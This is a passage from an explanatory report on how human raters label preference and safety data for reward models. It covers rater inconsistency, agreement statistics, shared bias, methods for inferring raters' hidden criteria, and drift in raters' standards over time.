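The 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were the same are better evidence. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three separate occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that in 25 cases the rater had no real preference, and that in 14 the rater had formed one on the spot.

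Some of these cases may not show inconsistent rating, since the same exchange, such as a user's thanks for good advice, can follow different conversations. The paper doesn't report how many identical exchanges received similar scores, so the conflict rate for identical exchanges is unknown. If the 683 pairs include all the identical exchanges, the rate is at least 6.4% and could be much higher.

In PluriHarms, all the similar pairs came from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged only three of these equivalent. In one of the other four, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, while the second asks what personal details it records, such as names. Nearly half the raters scored the second prompt more than 15 points higher. The researchers treat this as the correct response in their detailed analysis but count it as a conflict in their headline figure. Their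 percentages imply that about 106 of the 240 conflicts in PluriHarms were of this kind.

For the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the score gaps exceeded 15 points and 17% exceeded 30. One pair asks for ways to bypass a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Raters gave one wording an average of 80 and the other 65, so as a group they did not regard the two as equivalent. Another pair asks how to find weaknesses in an app by reverse engineering. The two versions averaged 48 and 49, but 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. This is stronger evidence that individuals are inconsistent, although only one version asks for "detailed steps".

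Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters were more lenient. They measured inconsistency by comparing how much a rater's scores varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of that rater's scores. The less consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the rest.

A lenient rater can look inconsistent on this measure. Suppose a strict rater scores every prompt about violence between 90 and 100, while a lenient one spreads the same prompts from 20 to 80 according to how serious they are. The lenient rater counts as less consistent, even if they would repeat every score exactly. In simulations with panels of five, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when the researchers drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. A developer who removed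 "inconsistent" raters might therefore make the standard stricter without intending to.

A more direct check is to show raters some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would add $250 to the $5,000 cost. Repeats would show when a rater's judgements change, but would not catch a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something else.

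### Criteria that merge into one impression

Raters can also consistently apply a different standard from the one they were given. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), using summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, including irrelevance, factual errors and self-contradiction. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5.

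Hosking and colleagues also included distractors, which were responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. A distractor is irrelevant to the prompt it is shown with, but it is no more likely to contain factual errors or contradict itself. Raters scored the distractor below the response beside it more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. However, they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the distractors. The researchers suspect that raters quickly formed a poor opinion of the whole response and then found more faults in it.

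Another possible explanation for the factual errors is that raters judged facts against the prompt, although the instructions told them not to. A sentence that is true of one product looks false under a prompt about another. The self-contradiction result is stronger evidence because self-contradiction depends only on the response. It also suggests a problem for methods that split a policy into narrow questions, because a response that makes a bad impression may fail several of them at once. Distractors are an extreme case, though, so the effect is probably smaller for ordinary responses.

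The problem did not show up in the agreement scores. Hosking and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but, for two labels, estimates chance agreement as pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that receive one of the labels. The table above has a kappa of 0.22 but an AC1 of 0.73. Among the crowdworkers, AC1 ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, which Hosking and colleagues describe as good agreement.

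AC1 can be high even when raters mark errors at random, if the error is rare. In a later experiment in the same paper, 3.5% of ordinary responses counted as refusals. Two raters who each marked 3.5% of responses at random would have an AC1 of about 0.93. The 0.94 is therefore weak evidence of real agreement, though the raters may well agree, because refusals are easy to recognise.

In the later experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively, and themselves checked a sample of the responses. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in the assertive responses. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. The researchers acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased, but those checks are the best available estimate of the true error rate. If most raters trust a confident tone, they will agree with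 one another about responses that are wrong.

### Random error and shared bias

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* tests how well reward models cope with wrong labels. An existing reward model supplied the "true" scores, and a simulated rater labelled pairs of responses. The rater picked the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference between the two true scores and β is the rater's skill. Values of β from 0.5 to 10 produced error rates from 38% down to 5%. The researchers trained small reward models on 40,000 labels, used each to choose the best of 500 responses, and measured how much the true score improved.

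Bradley–Terry models chose better responses than a simpler classifier when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but their performance fell more at higher error rates. The classifier learns whether each response won or lost without using the other response in the pair.

Reward models can learn from such poor labels because the simulated rater follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but with scores of β · r instead of r. Given enough labels, the reward model ranks every response correctly, with all the gaps between scores multiplied by β. With a less skilled rater, the developer therefore needs more labels, but the ranking doesn't change. The errors are also concentrated on pairs with nearly equal true scores, where a wrong choice matters little.

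Raters who share a bias can agree with each other on the wrong answer. Suppose a cautious, correct answer has a true score of 1, an assertive, false one has a true score of 0, and every rater unconsciously adds 3 points for assertiveness. The false answer then leads by 2 points, so 88% of raters prefer it, and two random raters agree 79% of the time. With more labels, the reward model would only learn the bias more precisely.

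Adding raters makes a majority vote more accurate when each rater is usually right, but less accurate when a shared bias makes each rater usually wrong. If each rater independently has a 38% chance of choosing the worse response in a pair, a majority of 25 raters is wrong about 11% of the time. If a shared bias raises each rater's chance of error to 62%, the majority is wrong about 89% of the time. The experiment does not cover the case of shared bias, because the simulated rater always favoured the response with the higher true score.

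In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues may have encountered a bias shared among their raters. Their summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and the raters preferred these summaries to ones that people had written. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspected that some raters used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

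The experiment also provides little evidence about thresholds, because choosing the best of 500 responses to one prompt requires only a ranking. Random error can move a threshold if raters miss violations more often than they report false ones. When 60% of raters called the warning about household cleaners unsafe, its cost was 0.41 and it failed. If a fifth of those raters overlook the problem but nobody's standard changes, only 48% call the warning unsafe, so its cost falls to −0.08 and it passes.

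### Acceptable responses that lose

Raters sometimes disagree because several responses are acceptable but the label allows only one. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three responses from different language models, and each participant could accept any number of responses. On 85 prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two participants.

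Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards this "hidden consensus". Only 286 of the participants' 625 acceptances went to winning responses. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted some practical advice and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations, but only the practical advice would win.

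The figure of 85 prompts does not show that participants shared a view of the additional responses. Participants accepted 65% of the responses overall. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support, close to the 79% that the study found. The written reasons that participants gave are better evidence, but the paper presents only a few examples. The instructions also said that there was no single correct answer, which may have encouraged people to accept more responses.

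The ranking of the winners is also fragile. Response A won on 57 prompts and response B on 36, although B received more acceptances in total. Because 44 prompts had no unique winner, a tie-breaking rule that favoured A could have produced A's lead.

The study shows how much a single-winner label leaves out when raters find most responses acceptable. Reward model training usually still gives losing responses a score, because pooled comparisons rank responses by Borda count, but that score does not show whether raters found a response acceptable. Asking about each response separately, as Chua and colleagues did, preserves that information.

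### Disagreement as error or as a difference in values

The usual approach treats disagreement between raters as error. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* describes the underlying assumption that each response has one true value and raters depart from it at random. Statisticians have worked this way for decades. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating each observer's error rates and combining the observers' judgements into a best estimate of the truth. Defenders argue that errors average out over many labels, and that a model with separate settings for each rater can account for those that don't.

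Others think disagreement among raters can be informative. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued this about data labelling in 2015, and Taylor Sorensen and colleagues extended the argument in 2024 to "pluralistic alignment", building AI systems that reflect a range of values. Chua and colleagues agree, citing a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% preferred equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of those in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. Hiring more raters would give a more precise measure of such a split but would not remove it.

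Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both sides assume too much, since a rater may have no stable preference to treat as either an error or a value. They accept that better models of error are available, but reply that inconsistent ratings tend to be lenient, so they don't cancel out. This reply depends on their measure, which can mistake leniency for inconsistency. They add that people who pass attention checks still give inconsistent ratings, so carelessness does not fully explain them. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent ratings would produce better reward models.

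Having raters score the same response more than once would help show how much of their disagreement comes from individual raters being inconsistent. Suppose the scores that different raters give one response have a variance of 400, and the scores that the same rater gives it on separate occasions have a variance of 100. About a quarter of the variation is then inconsistency, and the rest comes from lasting differences between raters. Those differences could be in values, in severity or in how raters read the instructions, and repeated scoring alone cannot distinguish them.

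For a developer who wants a fixed standard, whether a disagreeing label is an error depends partly on whether the written policy covers the case. For example, raters may disagree about a warning that names two household products that should not be mixed. If the policy forbids naming them, a rater who accepts the warning has made an error, even if they sincerely believe it is acceptable. If the policy doesn't cover the case, the label reflects the rater's opinion about what the policy should be. Treating the minority's labels as errors then makes the majority's opinion part of the standard, even though no one responsible for the policy has chosen it.

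## Studies that reconstruct the standard hidden in the labels

To decide whether a disagreeing label is an error, a developer needs to know which criterion the rater applied, but most datasets record only the judgement. Asking raters for their reasons is expensive and unreliable. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a judgement, and researchers have similar doubts about the reasoning that language models write. Several groups have therefore tried to infer the criterion from the labels.

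### Rules fitted to one rater at a time

Oesterling and colleagues fit a small, readable model to each rater's safe/unsafe labels and call it an Annotator Policy Model. The model first turns a text into a list of concepts, then predicts the rater's label from that list.

The researchers built the list by having GPT-4o name every word or phrase relevant to safety in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. They removed near-duplicates and grouped the rest, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. Another model then marks which concepts each text contains, about ten on average, by comparing the text's meaning with each concept's. The concepts are meant to describe what a text mentions, not whether it is harmful, so a difference between two raters' models should come from how the raters weigh the same facts.

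The second stage treats a text as safe unless something in it counts against it. In one version, the probability that the rater calls the text unsafe is

P(unsafe) = σ(b + Σ wⱼ · cⱼ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the text contains concept j and 0 otherwise, and no weight wⱼ can be negative. Suppose b is −2 and the weights for "ammunition" and "smuggling" are 1.5 and 1. A text with neither concept has a 12% chance of an unsafe label, a text with only ammunition has a 38% chance, and a text with both has a 62% chance. The other version is a list of rules, each a combination of concepts, and a text is unsafe if it matches any rule.

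This design rules out absurd criteria such as "safe if it mentions food", but it makes exceptions hard to represent. Some raters accept a slur when it is quoted in a history lesson, and no weight in the model can count the lesson as a reason for leniency. The concept list would need separate entries for hostile and educational uses of a slur, and telling these apart comes close to the interpretation the concepts are supposed to leave out.

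Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on five AI raters, which labelled BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons and responses from a second dataset, WildGuardMix. Their summary of the accuracy as above 80% fits only some of the results. The fitted models correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of an AI rater's held-out labels on BeaverTails, and between 74% and 80% on WildGuardMix. On WildGuardMix, the rule lists flagged only 48% to 62% of the responses that the AI rater had called unsafe. Predictions of the datasets' original labels were correct 90% to 91% of the time on BeaverTails and 76% to 77% on WildGuardMix.

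The researchers then checked whether the method could find a difference they had planted. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The concepts that appeared only in the first copy's model were all about drugs, and those only in the second's were all about weapons.

In a further test, GPT-4o edited texts that an AI rater had called unsafe, changing the concepts that the fitted model linked to that label. The AI rater's new label matched the model's new prediction for most of the edited texts. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, because removing a concept that merely accompanied the real cause would not change the label. But every edit was meant to make an unsafe text safe, and a change such as deleting the name of a chemical would make almost any rater more likely to call a text safe. The test therefore gives little evidence of whether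 the fitted model can distinguish between two similar raters.

### Error, ambiguity and values in the DICES dataset

The main application was to human raters in the DICES dataset, which contains 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. The users often try to provoke harmful replies. Each of 123 raters judged every conversation, giving 43,050 ratings, and safety experts supplied a reference label. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Oesterling and colleagues wrote a new concept list for this dataset, including descriptions of behaviour such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They fitted one list of rules to each rater's judgements and another to the experts' labels, then looked for rules that appeared only in the rater's list.

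They attribute the differences to operational failure (errors in doing the task), policy ambiguity, or value pluralism (real differences in what people consider harmful).

Some raters' rule was to mark a conversation unsafe when the user said something harmful, even though the chatbot had replied safely. The researchers classify this as an operational failure, because these raters seem to have judged the whole exchange. Others marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. A third pattern was to object to follow-up questions, which can invite the user to say more about a harmful topic. The experts called both kinds of reply safe, but the policy did not specify whether changing the subject was enough or how to treat follow-up questions, so the researchers classify both patterns as ambiguity.

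To look for differences in values, the researchers fitted rules to the majority label of each age, gender, education and ethnic group. In one conversation, a user claims that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot answers warmly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while raters from Generation X and older tended to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough, which college-educated raters judged unsafe and less educated raters judged safe.

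These group rules are weaker evidence than the individual ones. The rule behind the cough example combines four conditions, and the paper illustrates it with one conversation. A rule that matches only one or two of 350 conversations is more a description of those conversations than a criterion. The researchers also found that where groups' rules did not explain their disagreements, as with white raters, the rules were often just different descriptions of conversations that both groups had labelled the same way.

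Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding minority groups' rules to the majority's so that the combined model flags what any group considers harmful. Since a rule can only mark a text as unsafe, the combined standard would be at least as strict as the majority's on every response. Adding the rules of a group more lenient than the majority would not change the standard.

The three causes are also the researchers' interpretation, not an output of the method. A rater who marks a polite reply to a racist user as unsafe may have misread the instructions or may believe that a polite reply to racism is harmful, and the labels would be the same in either case. The researchers acknowledge that their models show which raters disagree about what, but not why.

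### When written principles leave the choice to the rater

An auditor can start from a list of principles and check where they determine the label, instead of inferring rules from each rater's labels. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea of discretion from legal theory, where it means a judge's freedom to decide when the law does not dictate the outcome. They use "alignment discretion" for the same freedom in a rater's choice between two responses.

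For each pair of responses, a principle can favour the first, favour the second or be indifferent. If at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, the principles are in consensus and the rater has nothing to decide. If two principles favour different responses, they conflict, and the rater has to choose which matters more. In one of the paper's examples, "take an aspirin" does better on being helpful and "see a doctor" does better on referring people to experts. If every principle is indifferent, the rater must still choose, but an auditor can learn nothing about the principles from that choice.

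Buyl and colleagues applied this to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data, and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. They used 21 principles from an earlier project on writing principles for chatbots, and GPT-4o judged each pair against each principle. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Raters also had to use their own judgement when all 21 principles favoured neither response, so the total share of pairs that needed discretion was larger.

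The paper's first measure, arbitrariness, is the share of consensus pairs in which the rater picked the response that the principles opposed. The second, discrepancy, is the share of principle pairs that a model prioritizes in a different order from the human raters. To get a rater's order of priorities, the researchers fit a weight w to each principle and sort the principles by weight. They choose the weights so that σ(w(c) − w(c′)) is as close as possible to the share of conflicts between principles c and c′ that c wins. This is the Bradley–Terry model with principles as the contestants.

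| Who chose between the responses | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness, PKU-SafeRLHF | Discrepancy, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Two reward models trained on each dataset | 21.8% and 22.9% | 13.6% and 13.1% | 14.3% and 20.5% | 15.9% and 16.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model for each dataset | 21.0% | 18.3% | 28.4% | 36.3% |
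| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

In HH-RLHF, human raters gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. Raters did not favour any one principle in every conflict. The reward models trained on the human labels reproduced this ranking fairly well, but when a general-purpose language model was asked to choose between the same responses, its choices implied a noticeably different ranking. The discrepancies have standard errors of about three to six percentage points, so small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

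The first measure can overstate how arbitrary the raters were. Anthropic let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was harmful, so they were not applying the 21 principles. A rater who consistently preferred accurate or shorter answers for a reason outside the list would count as arbitrary whenever the listed principles supported the other answer. Consensus also requires only one principle to support either answer, and GPT-4o judges which one it supports. If raters went against the principles in 10% of consensus pairs and GPT-4o independently misread the direction in 24%, the measured rate would be 0.10 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.90, or 29%. GPT-4o's own rate is below 1% because its choices are compared with its own readings of the principles.

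If human departures from consensus were random slips, training on thousands of labels should average most of them out, and the reward models would agree with the principles much more often than the raters did. On HH-RLHF, the rate of departures fell only from 28.9% for the raters to about 22% for the reward models. Some of the 22% must be the reward models' own errors, but the rest suggests that many departures follow a pattern that a network can learn from the text. That pattern could come from a criterion the raters used that isn't among the principles, or from a consistent misreading by GPT-4o, and the data don't show which.

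Changing the list of principles does not remove the need for discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles reduces indifference but probably creates more conflict, while making principles more specific reduces conflict but increases indifference. The order of priorities recovered from the labels also depends on what raters were asked to judge. In the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which has separate labels for overall preference, helpfulness and safety, the order behind the overall labels differed from the order behind the helpfulness labels on 25.6% of principle pairs, and from the order behind the safety labels on 32.1%.

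### Finding the criteria in the data

Both of these methods can find only criteria that someone has already listed. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives the list from the preference data instead. It reverses Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which a language model uses written principles to produce preferences. The inverse method writes principles that explain existing preferences, and AI raters then test those principles. A developer can read the resulting principles and look for biases that nobody intended to teach.

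*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, searches preference data with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a language model's internal state into a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Oesterling and colleagues chose a fixed list of 483 concepts instead, because an autoencoder tries to learn every concept the language model represents and needs far more data. A criterion missing from their list therefore cannot appear in any rater's model.

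A much larger study, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), measured how much extracted criteria of this kind can explain. Its dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour, which the researchers turned into 42 prediction tasks. The judgements came from decisions people had already made, such as whether a journal or conference accepted a paper or how many upvotes a story received, rather than from hired raters.

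The researchers built three predictors for each task. The first used only programs, which can check, for instance, whether a code change makes a failing test pass. The second added written criteria, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" for a mathematical answer, and a language model judged each text against each criterion. The third, the full model, was an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on the texts, the human decisions and the criterion scores.

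The criteria came from four existing methods. One shows a language model examples with their labels and asks it to propose criteria, then shows it the examples those criteria mislabelled and asks for more. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, keeps the features that best predict the labels and asks a language model what the texts with each feature have in common.

The researchers measured each predictor by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the share of the predictable preference that written criteria capture is

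share = (AUC of programs and criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, programs and written criteria together reached 0.665 and the full model reached 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the programs and criteria captured 57% of the full model's gain (0.165/0.292). Across fields, written criteria captured at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. Programs alone captured between 13% and 80%.

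### The part that nobody could name

The remaining gap could mean only that the search for criteria stopped too early. To estimate what further searching would add, Spangher and colleagues adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the last round of searching raised the AUC by G, and a fraction μ of that round's proposals were new, then the value still undiscovered is at most about

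G · μ / (1 − μ)

This equals G(μ + μ² + …), which treats each further round as adding μ times the gain of the one before. With a gain of 0.004 and 20% new proposals, continuing the search indefinitely would add about 0.001. The estimate assumes that the most valuable criteria tend to turn up first. The researchers checked it by stopping seven earlier searches at 30 points, and the later gains never exceeded the estimate. On the story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the projected limit was 0.668.

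Better instructions for the AI judge would raise the AUC by at most 0.05 on any task, and an ideal judge would raise it by at most 0.031. Using different statistical models to combine the same criteria made no difference.

The gap could also be too large because the full model uses cues unrelated to quality, such as a story's genre or posting time. When the researchers removed dozens of these cues, the full model's AUC on the story upvotes fell towards 0.73. They put the part beyond written criteria at 34% to 43% on this task, but the projected limits of 0.73 for the full model and 0.668 for the criteria would give 27%. This part's size depends on which cues count as irrelevant, but it is substantial either way.

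They then tried three ways to identify what the full model rewarded and the criteria missed. They looked for features shared by texts that the full model rated highly and the criteria did not, searched the full model's internal features with a sparse autoencoder, and had two people read 50 such texts per task and describe what they saw. The readers mentioned clear writing, a twist or a wider point at the end, and novelty. None of the three attempts closed more than 0.025 of the gap. The readers could recognise these qualities but often could not define them well enough for a language model to detect them.

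Spangher and colleagues compare what the written criteria missed to tacit knowledge, which people share but cannot fully state, though they do not claim to have proved that it is tacit knowledge. The criteria missed more when more people took part in the decision. For academic papers, the criteria captured 64% of what was predictable about prizes, 61% about acceptance and 58% about citations. But upvotes and citations also measure attention, and only peer review had the data to separate shared taste from differences between individuals. All the criteria came from language models or online sources, so an expert who wrote a rubric for one of these tasks might have named something that the searches missed.

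What the criteria leave out matters when they and the full model pick different winners. In those cases, among papers grouped for comparison by citations, people had favoured the full model's pick 4.4 times as often as the criteria's pick. For accepted answers on a mathematics site, the ratio was 1.4 to 1.

These tasks mostly concern quality and popularity, not compliance with a safety policy. A publisher would probably want to keep an unnamed quality that readers reliably prefer. If a safety team found that its raters' labels depended on something outside the written policy, it would have to identify that factor before deciding whether to keep it. Having a written code doesn't prevent judgements from depending on things outside it. Spangher and colleagues cite research by Daniel Ho on food-safety inspectors, who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same code to identical conditions.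 Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding more rules did not.

### Comparing labels with an expert's examples

If a standard is hard to put into words, an auditor can express it through examples. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use a small set of trusted labels and ask how each of the many training labels affects the reward model's errors on that set. Retraining the reward model without each label in turn would take far too long, so they estimate the effect with an influence function:

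influence of label i = −gᵥᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

The vector gᵢ is the direction in which the loss on label i changes fastest as the reward model's parameters change, and gᵥ is the corresponding direction for the loss on the trusted set. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves, which determines how far the parameters would move if label i counted slightly more. A positive result means that giving the label more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted set. H is too large to invert directly, so the researchers use an approximation and compress each label's vector from 42 million numbers to about 65,000.

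The first test used 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness labels, with 6.56% flipped to favour the longer response. The trusted set contained 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was short and helpful. Ranking the training labels by influence separated flipped from untouched labels with an AUC of 0.80, compared with about 0.6 for other statistical methods. The influence method's AUC was 0.71 for labels flipped to favour flattery.

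They also applied the method to the original, unflipped labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, against 13 of 100 random ones. Of the other suspicious labels, 38 were correct and 15 were ties, so deleting everything the method flags would also remove many correct labels.

The method flags labels that conflict with the trusted examples, so the choice of examples determines which labels look suspicious. When the researchers replaced their trusted pairs with pairs from HelpSteer2, a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62. Concise examples expose labels that favour length, but thorough examples could as easily expose labels that favour brevity. The method cannot show that the chosen examples represent the right standard.

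The second experiment simulated two raters who weighed criteria differently, an expert called Alice and a non-expert called Bob. Alice's scores were weighted sums of HelpSteer2's human ratings, with weights of 1.04 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. Bob used other weights and labelled 8,218 pairs, while Alice labelled 432. The researchers used Alice's labels to sort Bob's into helpful and harmful groups, then calculated the weights that best separated the groups and adjusted Bob's weights accordingly.

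Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and the similarity of his weights to hers rose by 0.45 on a measure whose maximum is 1. About 50 of Alice's labels were enough for this. But Alice and Bob shared the same underlying ratings, so they agreed about how correct every response was and differed only in how much correctness mattered. Real raters can also disagree about whether an answer is correct, and the experiment doesn't test whether the method can distinguish that from a difference in weights.

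The reward model's accuracy on Alice's labels rose by only 2.2%, although Bob's criteria had changed considerably. A developer who watched only that figure could easily have missed Bob's change of standard.

### Why several standards can fit the same labels

Suppose raters have labelled only two responses to the question about making a poisonous gas from household cleaners. They labelled the recipe unsafe and the safety advice, which names no products, safe. These labels fit a rule that a response is unsafe if it names the products, but they also fit a rule that it is unsafe if it gives amounts and steps. Only the first rule would make the warning that names two products but gives no recipe unsafe. More labels on recipes and general advice would not distinguish the rules, because both give the same labels to those responses.

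Weights are undetermined in the same way. Suppose a rater scores each response as w × accuracy + (1 − w) × caution, and an auditor wants to recover w from three preferences. For each pair, the table gives the chosen response's lead over the rejected one.

| Pair | Lead in accuracy | Lead in caution | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | w is above 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
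| 3 | −1 | 3 | w is below 3/4 |

Any w between 1/3 and 3/4 reproduces all three labels. If the first response in a new pair leads by 1 in accuracy and trails by 1 in caution, a rater with w = 0.4 prefers the second response and a rater with w = 0.7 prefers the first. A reward model trained on the three labels will end up with one of these standards for reasons unrelated to the rater.

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models that score responses, mostly reward models. Five strong ones scored between 83 and 95 on RewardBench. Leading models tended to prefer the response that went against a stereotype when the subject was race or religion, but the stereotypical response when it was gender or profession. Among the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, a higher score went with more avoidance of racial stereotypes (a correlation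 of 0.56) but, if anything, less avoidance of gender stereotypes (−0.37). This shows that doing well on the same benchmark doesn't fix a reward model's standard on questions the benchmark doesn't cover. It doesn't show that one dataset can produce several standards, because the models had different training data.

An audit therefore needs the same raters to label responses that would get different labels under the candidate standards. For the cleaners, they would label the warning with and without the product names, and ideally a recipe that gives amounts without naming the products. Oesterling and colleagues' test uses similar edits, but an AI rater relabelled them, not the people whose standard was in doubt. Each label also has to be recorded with the rater's identity, because pooling raters with different rules can produce a pattern that none of them follows.

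The wording of the test prompt also affects the result. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave one highly ranked reward model pairs of morally acceptable and unacceptable actions. It scored the acceptable action higher in 39.4% of pairs when the prompt was a generic question and in 99.6% when the prompt included explicit instructions. An auditor who used only the generic question would have concluded that the model's moral standard was backwards. To learn which standard a reward model applies in training, an auditor has to present prompts and responses in the form used in training.

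Error, ambiguity and differences in values can all produce the same label, so separating them takes a further step. Suppose a rater marks a chatbot's polite deflection of a harmful message as unsafe. The auditor could first remind the rater to judge only the reply. If the label changes, the original was probably an error. If it stays the same, the auditor could add a sentence to the policy saying that a deflection is acceptable. If the label changes then, the old wording was probably ambiguous. A rater who still objects probably disagrees with the policy. But a conscientious rater might follow the clarified policy while thinking it wrong, so the auditor would also have to ask what label the rater would give if they could write the policy themselves.

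## Studies of how raters' standards move

An audit can find only the standard raters applied when labelling, and that standard can drift while developers are still collecting labels. Researchers have looked for this drift within a single grading session, between two sessions a few weeks apart, and across more than a year of public votes.

### Criteria that change during grading

Some raters work out their criteria while they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this "criteria drift", after a study of nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's grades into automatic checks. Most participants used the supplied task, in which a language model lists the named entities in 100 tweets, and marked a sample of its outputs good or bad.

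Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of error they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first marked down any output that contained an entity other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of these two also said twice that they had marked an output bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, not because they thought it was bad.

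Nine people doing a short task can't show how common this is among trained raters with a written policy, but the proper-noun case is a warning because the rule moved towards what the model was already doing. A reward model trained on all the grades would learn a mixture of the strict and relaxed rules. One participant suggested making everyone look at 20 or more examples first. A developer could also have raters regrade their first items at the end.

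### One idea rated twice

Researchers can check whether a standard moves between sessions by including the same item in both. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) did this in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each participant rated seven research ideas in each of two sessions, a median of 23 days apart. A language model had written six of the ideas in each session. The seventh came from a recent published paper and was the same both times, but participants did not know it would return.

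The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so despite the paper's title, the study does not establish that the group's standard moved. It gives better evidence that individuals are inconsistent. The intraclass correlation between the two scores, which is 1 when everyone repeats their score exactly, was 0.59. Zhang and colleagues estimate a typical error of 1.6 points in each score, so a person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points (1.96 × √2 × 1.585) for us to be confident that their opinion had changed.

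The participants also rated each idea on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity. The weight of each criterion in the overall score did not change significantly between sessions. This is weak evidence that raters' priorities are more stable than their strictness, since a study of this size could easily miss small changes in the weights.

Between the sessions, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI rater to match the first set of scores and used it to choose the second set of ideas, which scored 0.29 points higher than the first. Subtracting each participant's change on the repeated idea turned this gain into a loss of 0.16, and they conclude that the improvement was only apparent. But the interval around the corrected figure, from −0.77 to 0.45, also includes the original gain. The correction adds a lot of noise because each person rated only one repeated idea. The change in a participant's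 score for that idea had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the average for 63 people has a standard error of 0.28, about as large as the gain.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

The largest study of drift uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and read answers from two unnamed language models. They can vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad", which is a form of the outside option. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

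Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of frozen models, whose versions never changed. Some were vendor releases with fixed names, such as gpt-4-0314, and others had openly released weights.

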